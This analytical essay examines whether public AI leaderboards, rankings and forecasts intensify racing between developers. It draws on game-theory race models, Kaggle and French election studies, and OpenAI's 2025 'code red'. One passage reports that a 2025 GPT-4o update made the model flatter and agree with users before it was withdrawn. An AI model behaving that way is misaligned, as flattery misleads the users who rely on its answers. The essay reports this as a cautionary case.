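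Decisiveness determines which effect is larger. As luck becomes more important, teams that know they are close quickly become more careful, while teams with private information at first hardly change their behaviour. In races that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, private information was more dangerous than public information when decisiveness (m) was below 6, and less dangerous above that. Having no information was never worse than having private information.

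An m of 6 is not especially low, because at that level a team that drops all its precautions beats an equally capable and fully careful rival more than 99% of the time. So public information was safer in this example even when cutting corners worked very well. The hazard also largely disappears at the other extreme, where the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% whether information is private or public, at the same values of µ and e.

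Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in the early stages of a new technology and high once the path is clear, as with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It later went ahead with the first test although some of the physicists still feared that it could ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same course, publishing developers' relative positions could help early on and do harm later. The AI race may already be fairly decisive if more computing power reliably produces a better model, but less so if unexpected ideas still determine who leads.

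Capability forecasts can therefore also affect the race without showing who is ahead. Developers act on how decisive they believe effort to be, and a smooth published curve may persuade them that extra effort reliably brings success. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk unnecessarily if it has no good basis.

They illustrate the model with historical races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was a public demonstration by a close rival. The United States then gave new priority to a satellite programme it had allowed to slip, and launched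 its first satellite four months after Sputnik.

The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the two effects, so the cases are a weak test of them. The missile case also doesn't fit the model very well, because teams with private information in the model have accurate expectations about their rivals in general, whereas the United States badly overestimated one particular rival. The episode is better evidence for publishing verified figures than for publishing whatever a competitor announces. Sputnik is closer to the worry about AI rankings, although it shows a government speeding up rather than cutting safety.

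Emery-Xu and colleagues also analyze a version of their model in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. Each side then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them, so the risk rises at every level of information. This version fits AI better, since companies in second and third place also release powerful AI systems. In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

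### When a competitor can give up

Every team in these models stays in the race to the end. In other models, competitors adjust their effort as the race goes on. The Harris and Vickers (1987) model predicts that the leader works harder than the follower, and harder still as the gap narrows. This increase resembles the closeness effect in elections.

Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, add the possibility that the goal can't be reached. Two competitors have to complete two stages, and nobody knows whether the first is possible. A competitor who learns that their rival has completed it has a reason to continue, because the goal is achievable (the encouragement effect), and a reason to stop, because they are behind (the competition effect).

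The researchers compare a real-time leaderboard with a contest that reveals nothing until someone finishes. Both contests have the same expected budget, and the leaderboard's final prize is large enough to keep a trailing competitor in. Secrecy makes it more likely that someone eventually finishes, because competitors who see no news on a leaderboard for a long time know that neither has succeeded, and they lose hope sooner. But when someone does finish, they finish faster on average with the leaderboard, because news of the first success keeps the other competitor working.

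A contest with a "silent period", which hides progress until a set date and then reveals it, can produce more innovation than one that always reveals progress or one that never does, if the competitors start out doubtful that the goal is possible. They keep working until the date to find out whether anyone has succeeded. Bimpikis and colleagues want contests to produce more innovation, so someone who wants AI development to slow down should reverse their advice. An evaluator who delays results until an announced date to calm a race could instead keep doubtful competitors in it for longer.

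In *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare tested these ideas in a laboratory with 360 students and 528 two-person contests. In each puzzle, players chose items of different weights and values to reach a target value without exceeding a knapsack's weight limit. In some contests, the first target might be impossible to reach. The first player to solve two puzzles won $5, while a player who quit could try an easier task to earn $1.

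Players who could follow their opponent's progress tended to quit when they learned they were behind, and the researchers found no evidence of the encouragement effect. When the first puzzle had a 40% chance of being impossible, a silent period increased the chance that someone would solve it in the contests where it was possible. The result for trailing players may not apply to AI companies, which can make money in second place and have no easy alternative to switch to.

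### When the news is a warning

Rivals can also learn about each other from warnings of danger, if they believe the warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to fund a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

Suspicion that a warning is exaggerated makes joint action harder. A lab also loses ground in the race by acting on a warning, so both labs wait for very strong evidence. Sharing only the most alarming results can deepen the suspicion. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently, so closeness has a benefit here that the 2013 model leaves out. The rival just behind the leader may be best placed to confirm a warning, but it also puts the most pressure on the leader's safety.

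Ding assumes that every warning is verified, so the rival doesn't have to decide whether to trust it. Because dangerous capabilities appear more often in advanced projects, a warning still suggests that the sender is ahead. The rival learns that rushing is riskier, but it also has more to gain from catching up.

In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the labs that find a danger are advanced, and the rival would accelerate if it thought the chance that a lab was advanced was above 60%. Advanced labs have more to lose if the rival accelerates, so only 18% of them publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others. This lowers the share of advanced labs among those that warn to exactly 60%. The rival is then indifferent between accelerating and not, and it accelerates after about 61% of warnings. If it always accelerated, more advanced labs would stay silent, their share among the labs that warn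 would fall below 60%, and the rival would no longer want to accelerate.

Rewarding labs for publishing warnings can backfire, because a larger reward produces more warnings but also makes the rival accelerate more often after each one. In the example, when a lab's total benefit from a warning rises from 4 to 7 units, the rival accelerates every time, and warnings increase the risk of an accident instead of reducing it. If labs also have a confidential way to alert the people who can fix the problem, some advanced labs use it, and the rival accelerates after only 8.3% of public warnings. The reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large, although it is still only 0.16 percentage points. The size of this improvement depends on the example's illustrative numbers. It also depends on the confidential channel not leaking, which seems optimistic in an industry where OpenAI acted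 within days on a rumour.

Ding also finds that public warnings are reliably helpful when a lab's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. In that case, the lab will warn only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival.

An accident might not slow the race much either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which the loser gets almost nothing. A limited disaster makes everyone think AGI is more dangerous, but losing is no less bad than before, so the pressure to be first remains. The paper concludes that such a disaster would slow the race only if it led to measures that change the rewards, such as legal liability or agreements to share the winner's profits.

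### When developers choose how fast to go

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the choice of speed directly, unlike the models in which teams choose a safety level. At every moment, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. When the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows with its own capability (at rate α) and shrinks with its rival's (at rate β).

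The outcome depends on the disaster rate, a single number for how dangerous racing is. If this rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, which here means moving no faster than safety. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between these cutoffs, either pacing or constant racing can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

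Both firms are better off pacing in most of the middle range, but neither can bring it about alone. If safety starts far behind, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to pacing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms see each other's models only when they are released, after a delay. A firm could race in secret during the delay and build a lead before its rival noticed. With the same numbers and a constant disaster rate of 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, their formula allows pacing only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6 units of time. One unit is the time a firm at full speed needs to gain one unit of capability. If the disaster rate is low enough, pacing is impossible however short the delay is, and if it is high enough, pacing is possible however long the delay is.

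This result differs from the 2013 one because teams can do more with the information. In the 2013 model, each team makes a single choice, so it can use a rival's position only to calculate how much risk to take. In a continuing race, a team can also check whether its rival is holding back, and respond if it isn't.

Leaderboards may provide little of this benefit because they mostly rank AI models that companies have already released. In this mathematical model, early information about unreleased AI models sustains pacing. A leaderboard could therefore show companies how close they are without giving them the early information they need to trust each other.

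*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed and decide only when to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going on alone. If the news arrives late, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining, because a firm that stops gives its rival a long lead before the rival finds out.

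An extension of the model allows for an irrational rival that will never stop. When firms trust each other moderately, a small improvement in detection can then make things worse. Each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first, and faster detection means it loses less by waiting. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still. A partial increase in transparency could therefore fail even if full transparency would work.

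### What the models leave out

Most of these models fit rankings better than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In the 2013 and 2023 models, someone always builds the technology, and the date doesn't affect the outcome. A forecast of AGI in 2028 instead of 2040 would therefore matter only if it also changed what teams believe about decisiveness or one another. The contest model comes closer to representing forecasts because competitors learn whether the goal is possible, but it doesn't include a published arrival date.

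The 2013 and 2023 models also measure safety rather than speed, because a team can get ahead only by taking fewer precautions. If public information lowers the risk of disaster in one of these models, development may still be just as fast. Bimpikis and colleagues model how long a project takes, but they leave out disasters. The two models by Fudenberg and Koh include speed and danger, but they assume that firms know how likely a disaster is at each level of capability, while real developers disagree widely about this.

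In most of the models, all rivals receive accurate information at the same time. Real companies can choose which results to release, and a leaderboard may rank two AI systems in the wrong order. In the 2013 model, an error that made the leaders look closer than they are would encourage corner-cutting, while one that exaggerated the gap would discourage it.

None of these models includes backers, so publishing a ranking doesn't change the stakes. In reality, a public ranking may make first place more valuable by attracting customers and investors to the leader. In the 2013 model, that would work like an increase in enmity. With both µ and enmity at 0.5, moving from private to public information reduces the risk from 78% to 67%. If the publicity also raised enmity to 1, the risk would be 83%, higher than the 78% with private information.

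## How public rankings affect competitors in contests and AI developers

The mathematical models give conflicting predictions about whether rivals try harder when they can see the standings, and nobody has fitted them to data on AI companies. But researchers have measured how people respond to a live leaderboard in online contests.

### Kaggle contests with and without a leaderboard

Kaggle is a website where organisations offer prizes for the most accurate predictions, for example in identifying plankton species from images. Teams can submit many attempts before the deadline, and a public leaderboard shows everyone's scores as they come in. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studied 57 of these contests, which had an average prize of about $30,000 and an average of 894 teams.

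Teams were more likely to give up the further they fell behind the top score. Each standard deviation of distance raised the chance that a submission was the team's last by 2.8 percentage points. Distance made almost no difference among the best-scoring quarter of teams.

The strongest teams even seemed to work harder after someone noticeably raised the top score. Teams that went on to finish in the top ten then made about 5% more submissions, while the others made about 4% fewer. This difference may be partly circular, because a team that keeps submitting is more likely to finish in the top ten. But if it is real, the top ten are probably a better guide to leading AI developers than the hobbyists who drop out.

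All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall could not compare them directly with contests that had none. They estimated how much effort each attempt took and how widely players' scores varied, then simulated the same contests with each player seeing only their own scores. In the simulations, hiding the leaderboard reduced submissions by about 21% and the best score by 1.7%. Most of the lost submissions were from strong players. A strong player who gets a good score early and can't see anyone else's may stop without realizing that it isn't good enough to win.

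The leaderboard lowered the best score in about a fifth of the simulated contests. It increased submissions most where each attempt was expensive relative to the prize and where strong players' scores varied a lot. AI developers' large training runs are expensive and have uncertain results, which suggests that rankings would affect developers strongly, but the prize is also far larger.

Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment that assigned 220 students to 44 identical contests of five people. Each contest lasted ten days and had a $50 prize, and a random half of the contests had a leaderboard. Those with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 for the rest, and their best scores were higher.

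That is a huge difference, but the students without a leaderboard received no feedback, so they apparently couldn't see their own scores either. Part of the effect may therefore come from students learning how well they were doing, which AI companies can find out by testing their own models. The simulated 21% is a better guide to the effect of seeing rivals' scores, although it depends on the simulation's assumptions.

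In most of the 57 contests, the estimated total cost of submissions exceeded the prize. Competition can lead people to collectively spend more than winning is worth, even when each person acts sensibly. The contests provide evidence only about effort, because Kaggle players can't endanger anyone by submitting too hastily.

Competitors can also respond by joining forces. Lemus and Marshall (2023) found in *Teamwork in Contests* that players form more teams when competitive pressure is greater. Google's merger of its two AI laboratories in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, may have been a similar response.

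### French candidates who finish just ahead of a rival

On Kaggle, a team with a better rank also has a better score, so it is hard to tell which of the two its rivals respond to. *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects* (Granzier, Pons and Tricaud, 2019), the study of 22,557 French election contests mentioned earlier, isolates the effect of rank. French local and parliamentary elections have two rounds a week apart, and up to four candidates can qualify for the second. The study compares candidates who finished one place apart in the first round with almost the same number of votes, a method called regression discontinuity design. These candidates should be about equally popular, so if they do very differently in the second round, rank is the likely reason.

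| First-round rank | Increase in chance of staying in the race | Increase in chance of winning | Increase in second-round vote share, if still in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First instead of second | 5.6 points | 5.8 points | At least 1.3 points |
| Second instead of third | 23.5 points | 9.9 points | At least 4.0 points |
| Third instead of fourth | 14.6 points | 2.2 points | At least 2.5 points |

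Many lower-ranked candidates withdrew because allied parties had agreed that only their candidate with the most votes should continue. Voters also moved toward the higher-ranked candidate, partly to stop a third candidate from winning. But first place still helped in run-offs with only two candidates, where there was no third candidate to stop. Granzier and colleagues attribute this to voters wanting to be on the winning side. They found no sign that higher-ranked candidates got more newspaper coverage or that differences in campaign spending explained the results. In 19 other countries with two-round elections, finishing first instead of second raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points.

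The candidates' withdrawals are a poor guide to how AI companies will behave. OpenAI and Google have no agreement that the lower-ranked company will stop, and both can make money at once. The voters' response is a better guide to how the companies' backers will behave, and it suggests that some people follow a rank even when the difference behind it is tiny. The effect was much larger when the two candidates had similar politics, because voters then gave up less by switching. Customers may find it just as easy to switch between two similar chatbots.

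The largest effects came from ranking second rather than third. If backers of AI companies behave the same way, a company may be hurt more by falling out of the top two than by losing first place, because customers may not bother to try a supplier ranked third or lower.

### OpenAI's "code red"

The best-documented case of an AI developer responding to a rival's success began on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the model is about three points above the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro.

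On 1 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that he was declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he asked for a "surge" of work on the chatbot and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents. The people responsible for ChatGPT held a daily call, and Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams to speed up development, according to a Verge report quoted on Slashdot.

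Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told a conference the following week that a big part of the code red was pushing to improve the models faster (Fortune, 2025). Altman also wrote in the memo, "We should be at the top of things like LM arena." Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* quotes this line from the Wall Street Journal. LM Arena ranks models by users' votes on which of two models' answers to the same prompt is better.

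OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week*, the company had planned to release it later in the month but moved the date up in response to Gemini 3. 9to5Mac cited a report in The Verge that the new date was 9 December. It noted that GPT-5.2 was due less than a month after GPT-5.1, which had come three months after GPT-5.

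OpenAI denied that the model was a direct response. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said it had been in the works "for many months" and that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week. Other executives said selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks. As Kahn (2025) observes in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, this would mean that OpenAI had finished the model before Altman declared the code red.

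OpenAI's reply and the press reports can both be true, because a company can spend many months on a model and still release it two weeks early. The customer testing doesn't settle the matter either. Gemini 3 came out 23 days before GPT-5.2, so if "several weeks" means three, the testing started just after Google's release. OpenAI's account makes it very unlikely that the code red led OpenAI to create GPT-5.2, but it doesn't show whether Google's success changed the release date. If the original date was in December, OpenAI released the model at most 20 days early.

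There is no evidence that OpenAI skipped safety tests to meet the date. Simo said the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures. The reports don't give the originally planned length of the safety tests.

It is also unclear whether the code red sped up AI development overall. OpenAI moved people to ChatGPT from other projects, including its work on agents, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the company might have to pause its pursuit of AGI. A company trying to rank first on a chatbot leaderboard may neglect the research that would bring more powerful systems sooner.

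### The ranking, the product and the lost users

Altman had several reasons besides the leaderboards to worry about Google in December 2025. Gemini's app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by October, before Gemini 3 was released. Google could also put Gemini into its nine products with more than a billion users each. Its image generator, Nano Banana Pro, was popular with people who didn't follow benchmarks.

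Business customers were another concern. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*, cite an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that OpenAI's share of the market had fallen to 27%, with Anthropic on 40% and Google on 21%. OpenAI disputed the figures and noted that Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

Google's staff also said that part of Gemini 3's improvement came from pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Many people in the industry had believed that pretraining would bring few further gains. Kahn and colleagues mention rumours that several of OpenAI's own large pretraining runs had failed to beat earlier models. If the rumours were true, Google's statement would have alarmed OpenAI's researchers even without a published ranking.

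OpenAI could test Gemini 3 itself once Google had released it, so it didn't need a public leaderboard to find out how good the model was. Altman wrote in his memo that a forthcoming OpenAI model did better than Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. The leaderboards may still have mattered because they showed customers, investors and staff that OpenAI was behind. They also gave the company a target that everyone could check.

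Other code reds suggest that a rival's product can trigger one without a public ranking. Google declared one in 2022 after ChatGPT became popular, which had nothing to do with test scores. OpenAI had already called shorter ones in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude. Kahn and colleagues quote Altman as saying, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." With that attitude, OpenAI would probably have reacted to Gemini 3 even without a leaderboard, though perhaps with less attention to LM Arena.

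Altman later said that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT's figures less than he had feared and that OpenAI would end the code red by January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. So OpenAI had reorganised its work before it knew how many users it would lose.

### Similar cases in 2026

OpenAI changed course again in 2026, but mainly for commercial reasons. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI began to close side projects such as its video app, Sora, and DT Next's *High-wire act* describes a shift toward coding tools for businesses as the company prepared to go public. Altman told TIME that OpenAI had also fallen behind where it wanted to be in pretraining. He was comparing the company with its own plans and with Anthropic's sales,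 and a leaderboard would have added little to either comparison.

In the same interview, Altman said that OpenAI was slowing down because safety mattered more than momentum, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*. This is a counterexample to the idea that a company always speeds up when it is behind. The slowdown followed a turbulent few months, so OpenAI may have had little choice. But eight months earlier, it had responded to a smaller setback with a surge.

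### How long each model stays on top

If rankings cause racing mainly when rivals are close, their effect depends on how close the leading AI developers are. Epoch AI measured how long each model had the highest score on its index. GPT-4 led for almost a year. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead, typically for about seven weeks each.

| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days at the top |
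|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

The seven-week figure is the time before any better model appears, including one from the same company, and the lead rarely passed between companies. OpenAI's o3-pro lost first place to GPT-5, which lost it to GPT-5 Pro. On Epoch AI's scores, an OpenAI model was at the top from June 2025 to June 2026 except for the 23 days between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

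The companies' scores were still close. GPT-5.2 scored 153.75 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.43, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 161.0, finishing 0.3 points behind OpenAI's first-place GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. These scores are the latest estimates, so people at the time may have seen a slightly different order.

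The size of the gap is therefore a better measure of closeness than how long a lead lasts. A company that replaces its own top-ranked model every two months may be far ahead of its rivals or barely ahead, and the number of days in the lead doesn't show which.

### Do rivals release models soon after losing first place?

AI developers often release models close together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and both scored higher than any earlier model. That April, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek released new flagship models within nine days.

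Some of these releases may have come close together by chance. Epoch AI's data show at least 15 major releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between mid-November 2025 and early June 2026, or about one every two weeks. At that rate, many would fall within days of each other even if no company were responding to a rival. Companies may also release models at similar times because they share deadlines, such as the end of the year, or get new chips at around the same time.

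Two releases on the same day are especially hard to interpret. Neither company could have built its model in response to the other's announcement, but one might have heard about the other's plans and moved its own release date. That company would have been responding to a leak or a rumour, since no leaderboard could yet have ranked either model.

A better test would be whether a company that has just lost first place releases its next model sooner than it otherwise would have, but there are very few cases to study. In the year to June 2026, OpenAI clearly lost the lead only once, to Google, and responded 23 days later. Google then lost the lead back to OpenAI. It released a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, six days later, but took 70 days to release the improved Gemini 3.1 Pro. In six days, Google could have done little more than choose Flash's release date.

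### Tuning models to the test

Developers can also climb a leaderboard without building a much better model. According to Turing Post's summary, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of LM Arena (then Chatbot Arena), found that large labs entered many private variants of a model and kept only the top score. The large labs also received more user prompts than other developers did, which gave them more data for learning what voters liked.

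Publishing only the best score from many variants raises a company's score even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose that luck in who votes and what they ask moves each score up or down by about 5 points (one standard deviation). A company that enters one variant will on average get the score it deserves, while a company that enters 20 equally good variants and publishes the highest score will on average get about 9 points more. If the variants differ, the company also learns which style voters prefer, and that may have more to do with tone than with ability.

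This tuning could ease racing or make it worse. Staff who are tuning models for a leaderboard are not making AI more powerful, so a leaderboard that is easy to game may divert some of the effort it provokes away from advancing AI. But tuning can also make a weaker company look level with the leader, and in the 2013 race model that error encourages companies to cut corners.

Tuning also has risks. In 2025, a small change in training made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with them. Automated tests missed the problem, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Nobody has shown that the company made the change to climb a leaderboard, but a ranking based on which answers users prefer rewards the same behaviour. In his code red memo, Altman also asked for "better use of user signals", which Tangermann interprets as relying more on user feedback and less on checks by professionals.

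OpenAI still cared about LM Arena after the criticism, since Altman wrote his memo later the same year. Composite scores such as Epoch AI's are harder to game, because a company would have to tune its model to dozens of tests at once. Kaggle guards against gaming more directly by calculating public scores from one part of the test data and final scores from another, without telling players which part is which. Even on a leaderboard that is hard to game, first place often depends on luck. In Lemus and Marshall's contests, the public and final scores were almost perfectly correlated, but the team at the top of the public leaderboard at the end won only 29 of the 57 contests.

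### Do money, customers and recruits follow rankings?

Rankings influence customers and investors in other fields. *The Large Effects of a Small Win* (Granzier-Nakajima, Pons and Tricaud, 2021), an earlier version of the French study, cites research on how hospital rankings affect patient numbers and how asset rankings affect trading. There is much less evidence for AI, and a good deal of it suggests that rankings don't have this influence.

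Business customers have not always favored the top-ranked company. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index for most of the second half of 2025, when Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had the largest share of the business market. Anthropic was also ahead in revenue in August 2026, even though OpenAI had had the top-ranked model for nearly all of the previous year. Many of these customers were buying coding tools, so they may have relied more on coding tests or their own trials than on a general ranking.

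Kahn and colleagues cite website visits as evidence that Google was catching up. Visits to Gemini's website rose by 14% in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3, while visits to ChatGPT's fell from about 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion. But November is one day shorter than October, which is enough to explain ChatGPT's entire fall. Gemini's rise is too large for that explanation, though Google also released its new image generator that month. The economist Ajay Agrawal told Fortune that people were moving to Gemini partly because Google had built it into products they already used.

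Researchers sometimes join companies that are behind. Goldman reports that dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Thinking Machines, a new company founded by a former OpenAI executive, and for Meta's new AI laboratory. Neither had a top-ranked model. Researchers may make such moves for more money or influence.

Investors' reactions to rankings are harder to judge, because investors make a few large decisions and negotiate them in private. Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in December 2025, during the code red. The two companies had presumably been talking for some time, so the deal is weak evidence of how Disney reacted to Gemini 3. It does suggest that three weeks in second place did not deter a large backer.

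None of this rules out a bandwagon effect. Anthropic might have grown even faster with the top-ranked model, and a small, unknown company may need a high rank to get a first meeting with investors. But if such an effect exists among the largest developers, other influences on their sales and recruitment have hidden it.

### How to measure a leaderboard's own effect

In all of these cases, a new ranking usually arrives with a new product, so isolating the ranking's effect requires situations in which the ranking changes but the product does not.

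AI models often finish almost level, and whether GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro scores higher is close to a matter of luck. Researchers could therefore use the French method to compare what happens to models that narrowly come first or second. But French candidates can't control their results to within a few votes, while an AI company can test a model privately and hold it back until it is sure to win. The companies that narrowly win may then differ from those that narrowly lose, for instance by being better at tuning.

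Revisions to existing scores can help researchers separate the effect of a ranking from the effect of a new release. Epoch AI recalculates its index when it adds new tests, and LM Arena's scores move as more people vote, so two models can swap places even though neither company has released anything. If customers then move toward the model that rose, or the company whose model fell brings its next release forward, the ranking itself is probably responsible. Researchers would need to exclude swaps caused by new tests that reveal a real weakness, because customers might be responding to the weakness.

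A leaderboard's operators could also run an experiment by adding each new model after a random delay of zero to eight weeks. Everyone could use the model from its release, so any reaction that followed the ranking date rather than the release date would be due to the ranking. Other leaderboards would have to take part, because otherwise developers would check the rankings there.

The small number of cases would seriously limit the experiment. Suppose release dates vary by about 20 days for other reasons, and an immediate ranking brings a rival's next release forward by five days compared with a delayed one. Researchers would need about 500 changes of leader to have a good chance of detecting this effect. Epoch AI has recorded about seven a year, so the experiment would take around 70 years. To detect an effect of 20 days, they would need only about 32 changes, or a little over four years.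 Including rankings for separate skills such as coding and mathematics would help, although the same few companies would appear repeatedly.

Customers are much easier to study because there are so many of them. A website that sells access to many models could show the ranking to a random half of its visitors and compare what the two groups buy. A few weeks of data might be enough to show whether first place itself attracts customers, apart from the model's quality.

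Better records from developers might be more useful than more cases. A company could give an auditor its planned release dates and safety-testing schedule every month, under an agreement to keep them secret for a year. When a rival took first place, the auditor could compare the company's plans from before and after. If OpenAI had been doing this in November 2025, the auditor would know whether it moved up the release of GPT-5.2, by how many days, and whether it shortened any safety tests to do so.

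## How published AI forecasts affect developers, investors and governments

The effects of forecasts are harder to trace than those of rankings, because a reader may act on a forecast years later and for several reasons at once. The best evidence is usually what people wrote about their decisions at the time. A claim that a publication changed someone's behaviour counts here as documented if that person said so or records from the time show it. It counts as plausible if the timing and motives fit but something else could explain the events, and as unsupported if nobody has offered good evidence.

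### Warnings and the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for more than two decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone. In February 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduces the tweet, reports that readers were unsure how to take it. The tweet may have been partly a joke at a critic's expense, so it is weak evidence on its own.

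The founders' private emails are better evidence, because they wrote them before they had a history to defend. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects those that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015, Altman told Musk he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". By then, both men had publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI.

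Altman's argument depended on three beliefs: that AI would be extremely powerful, that somebody would build it anyway, and that Google would probably get there first. The warnings mainly supplied the first. In court in April 2026, Musk put more weight on Google. He said that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and "There was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This testimony suited Musk's case, but the 2015 emails support the part about Google.

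The emails show that fear of powerful AI and of Google helped motivate OpenAI's founders, and that they were racing almost from the start. In November 2015, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion of funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI wouldn't look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff, OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000 each. In February 2016, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He called for "a high sense of urgency" and wrote that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

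Musk came up with that 10% himself, deliberately leaning high, rather than taking it from a published forecast or leaderboard. An independent assessment of how far DeepMind was from AGI might have calmed him, though he might not have believed it because he preferred to overestimate rivals.

The claim about DeepMind is partly documented. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at Yudkowsky's annual conference and secured his backing. But Thiel's reasons seem to have had little to do with the warnings. A LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, says he was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the idea was contrarian, and stopped by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and mainstream. Jaan Tallinn, an investor worried about AI, joined in later rounds and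 ended up with about 1% of the company.

The warnings may have brought AGI closer overall. Altman told Bloomberg that AGI was so far from the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him about it, according to Fortune (2025), and a few enthusiasts can matter a great deal in a field that small. But neural networks were already improving quickly, and Google had bought DeepMind before OpenAI existed. Without the warnings, the leading companies might have started a little later and cared less about safety.

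At least one warning seems to have encouraged caution. In January 2016, a correspondent sent Musk an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander argued that giving away advanced AI could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, and Musk agreed. OpenAI later became less open, but it also had commercial reasons to do so.

All of these warnings were about what AI might do, and few readers would have inferred a date from them. A forecast with a specific year, such as 2028, might have a different effect.

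### OpenAI's dates for an automated researcher

In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) quotes him as saying he chose this target because it was easier to define than AGI.

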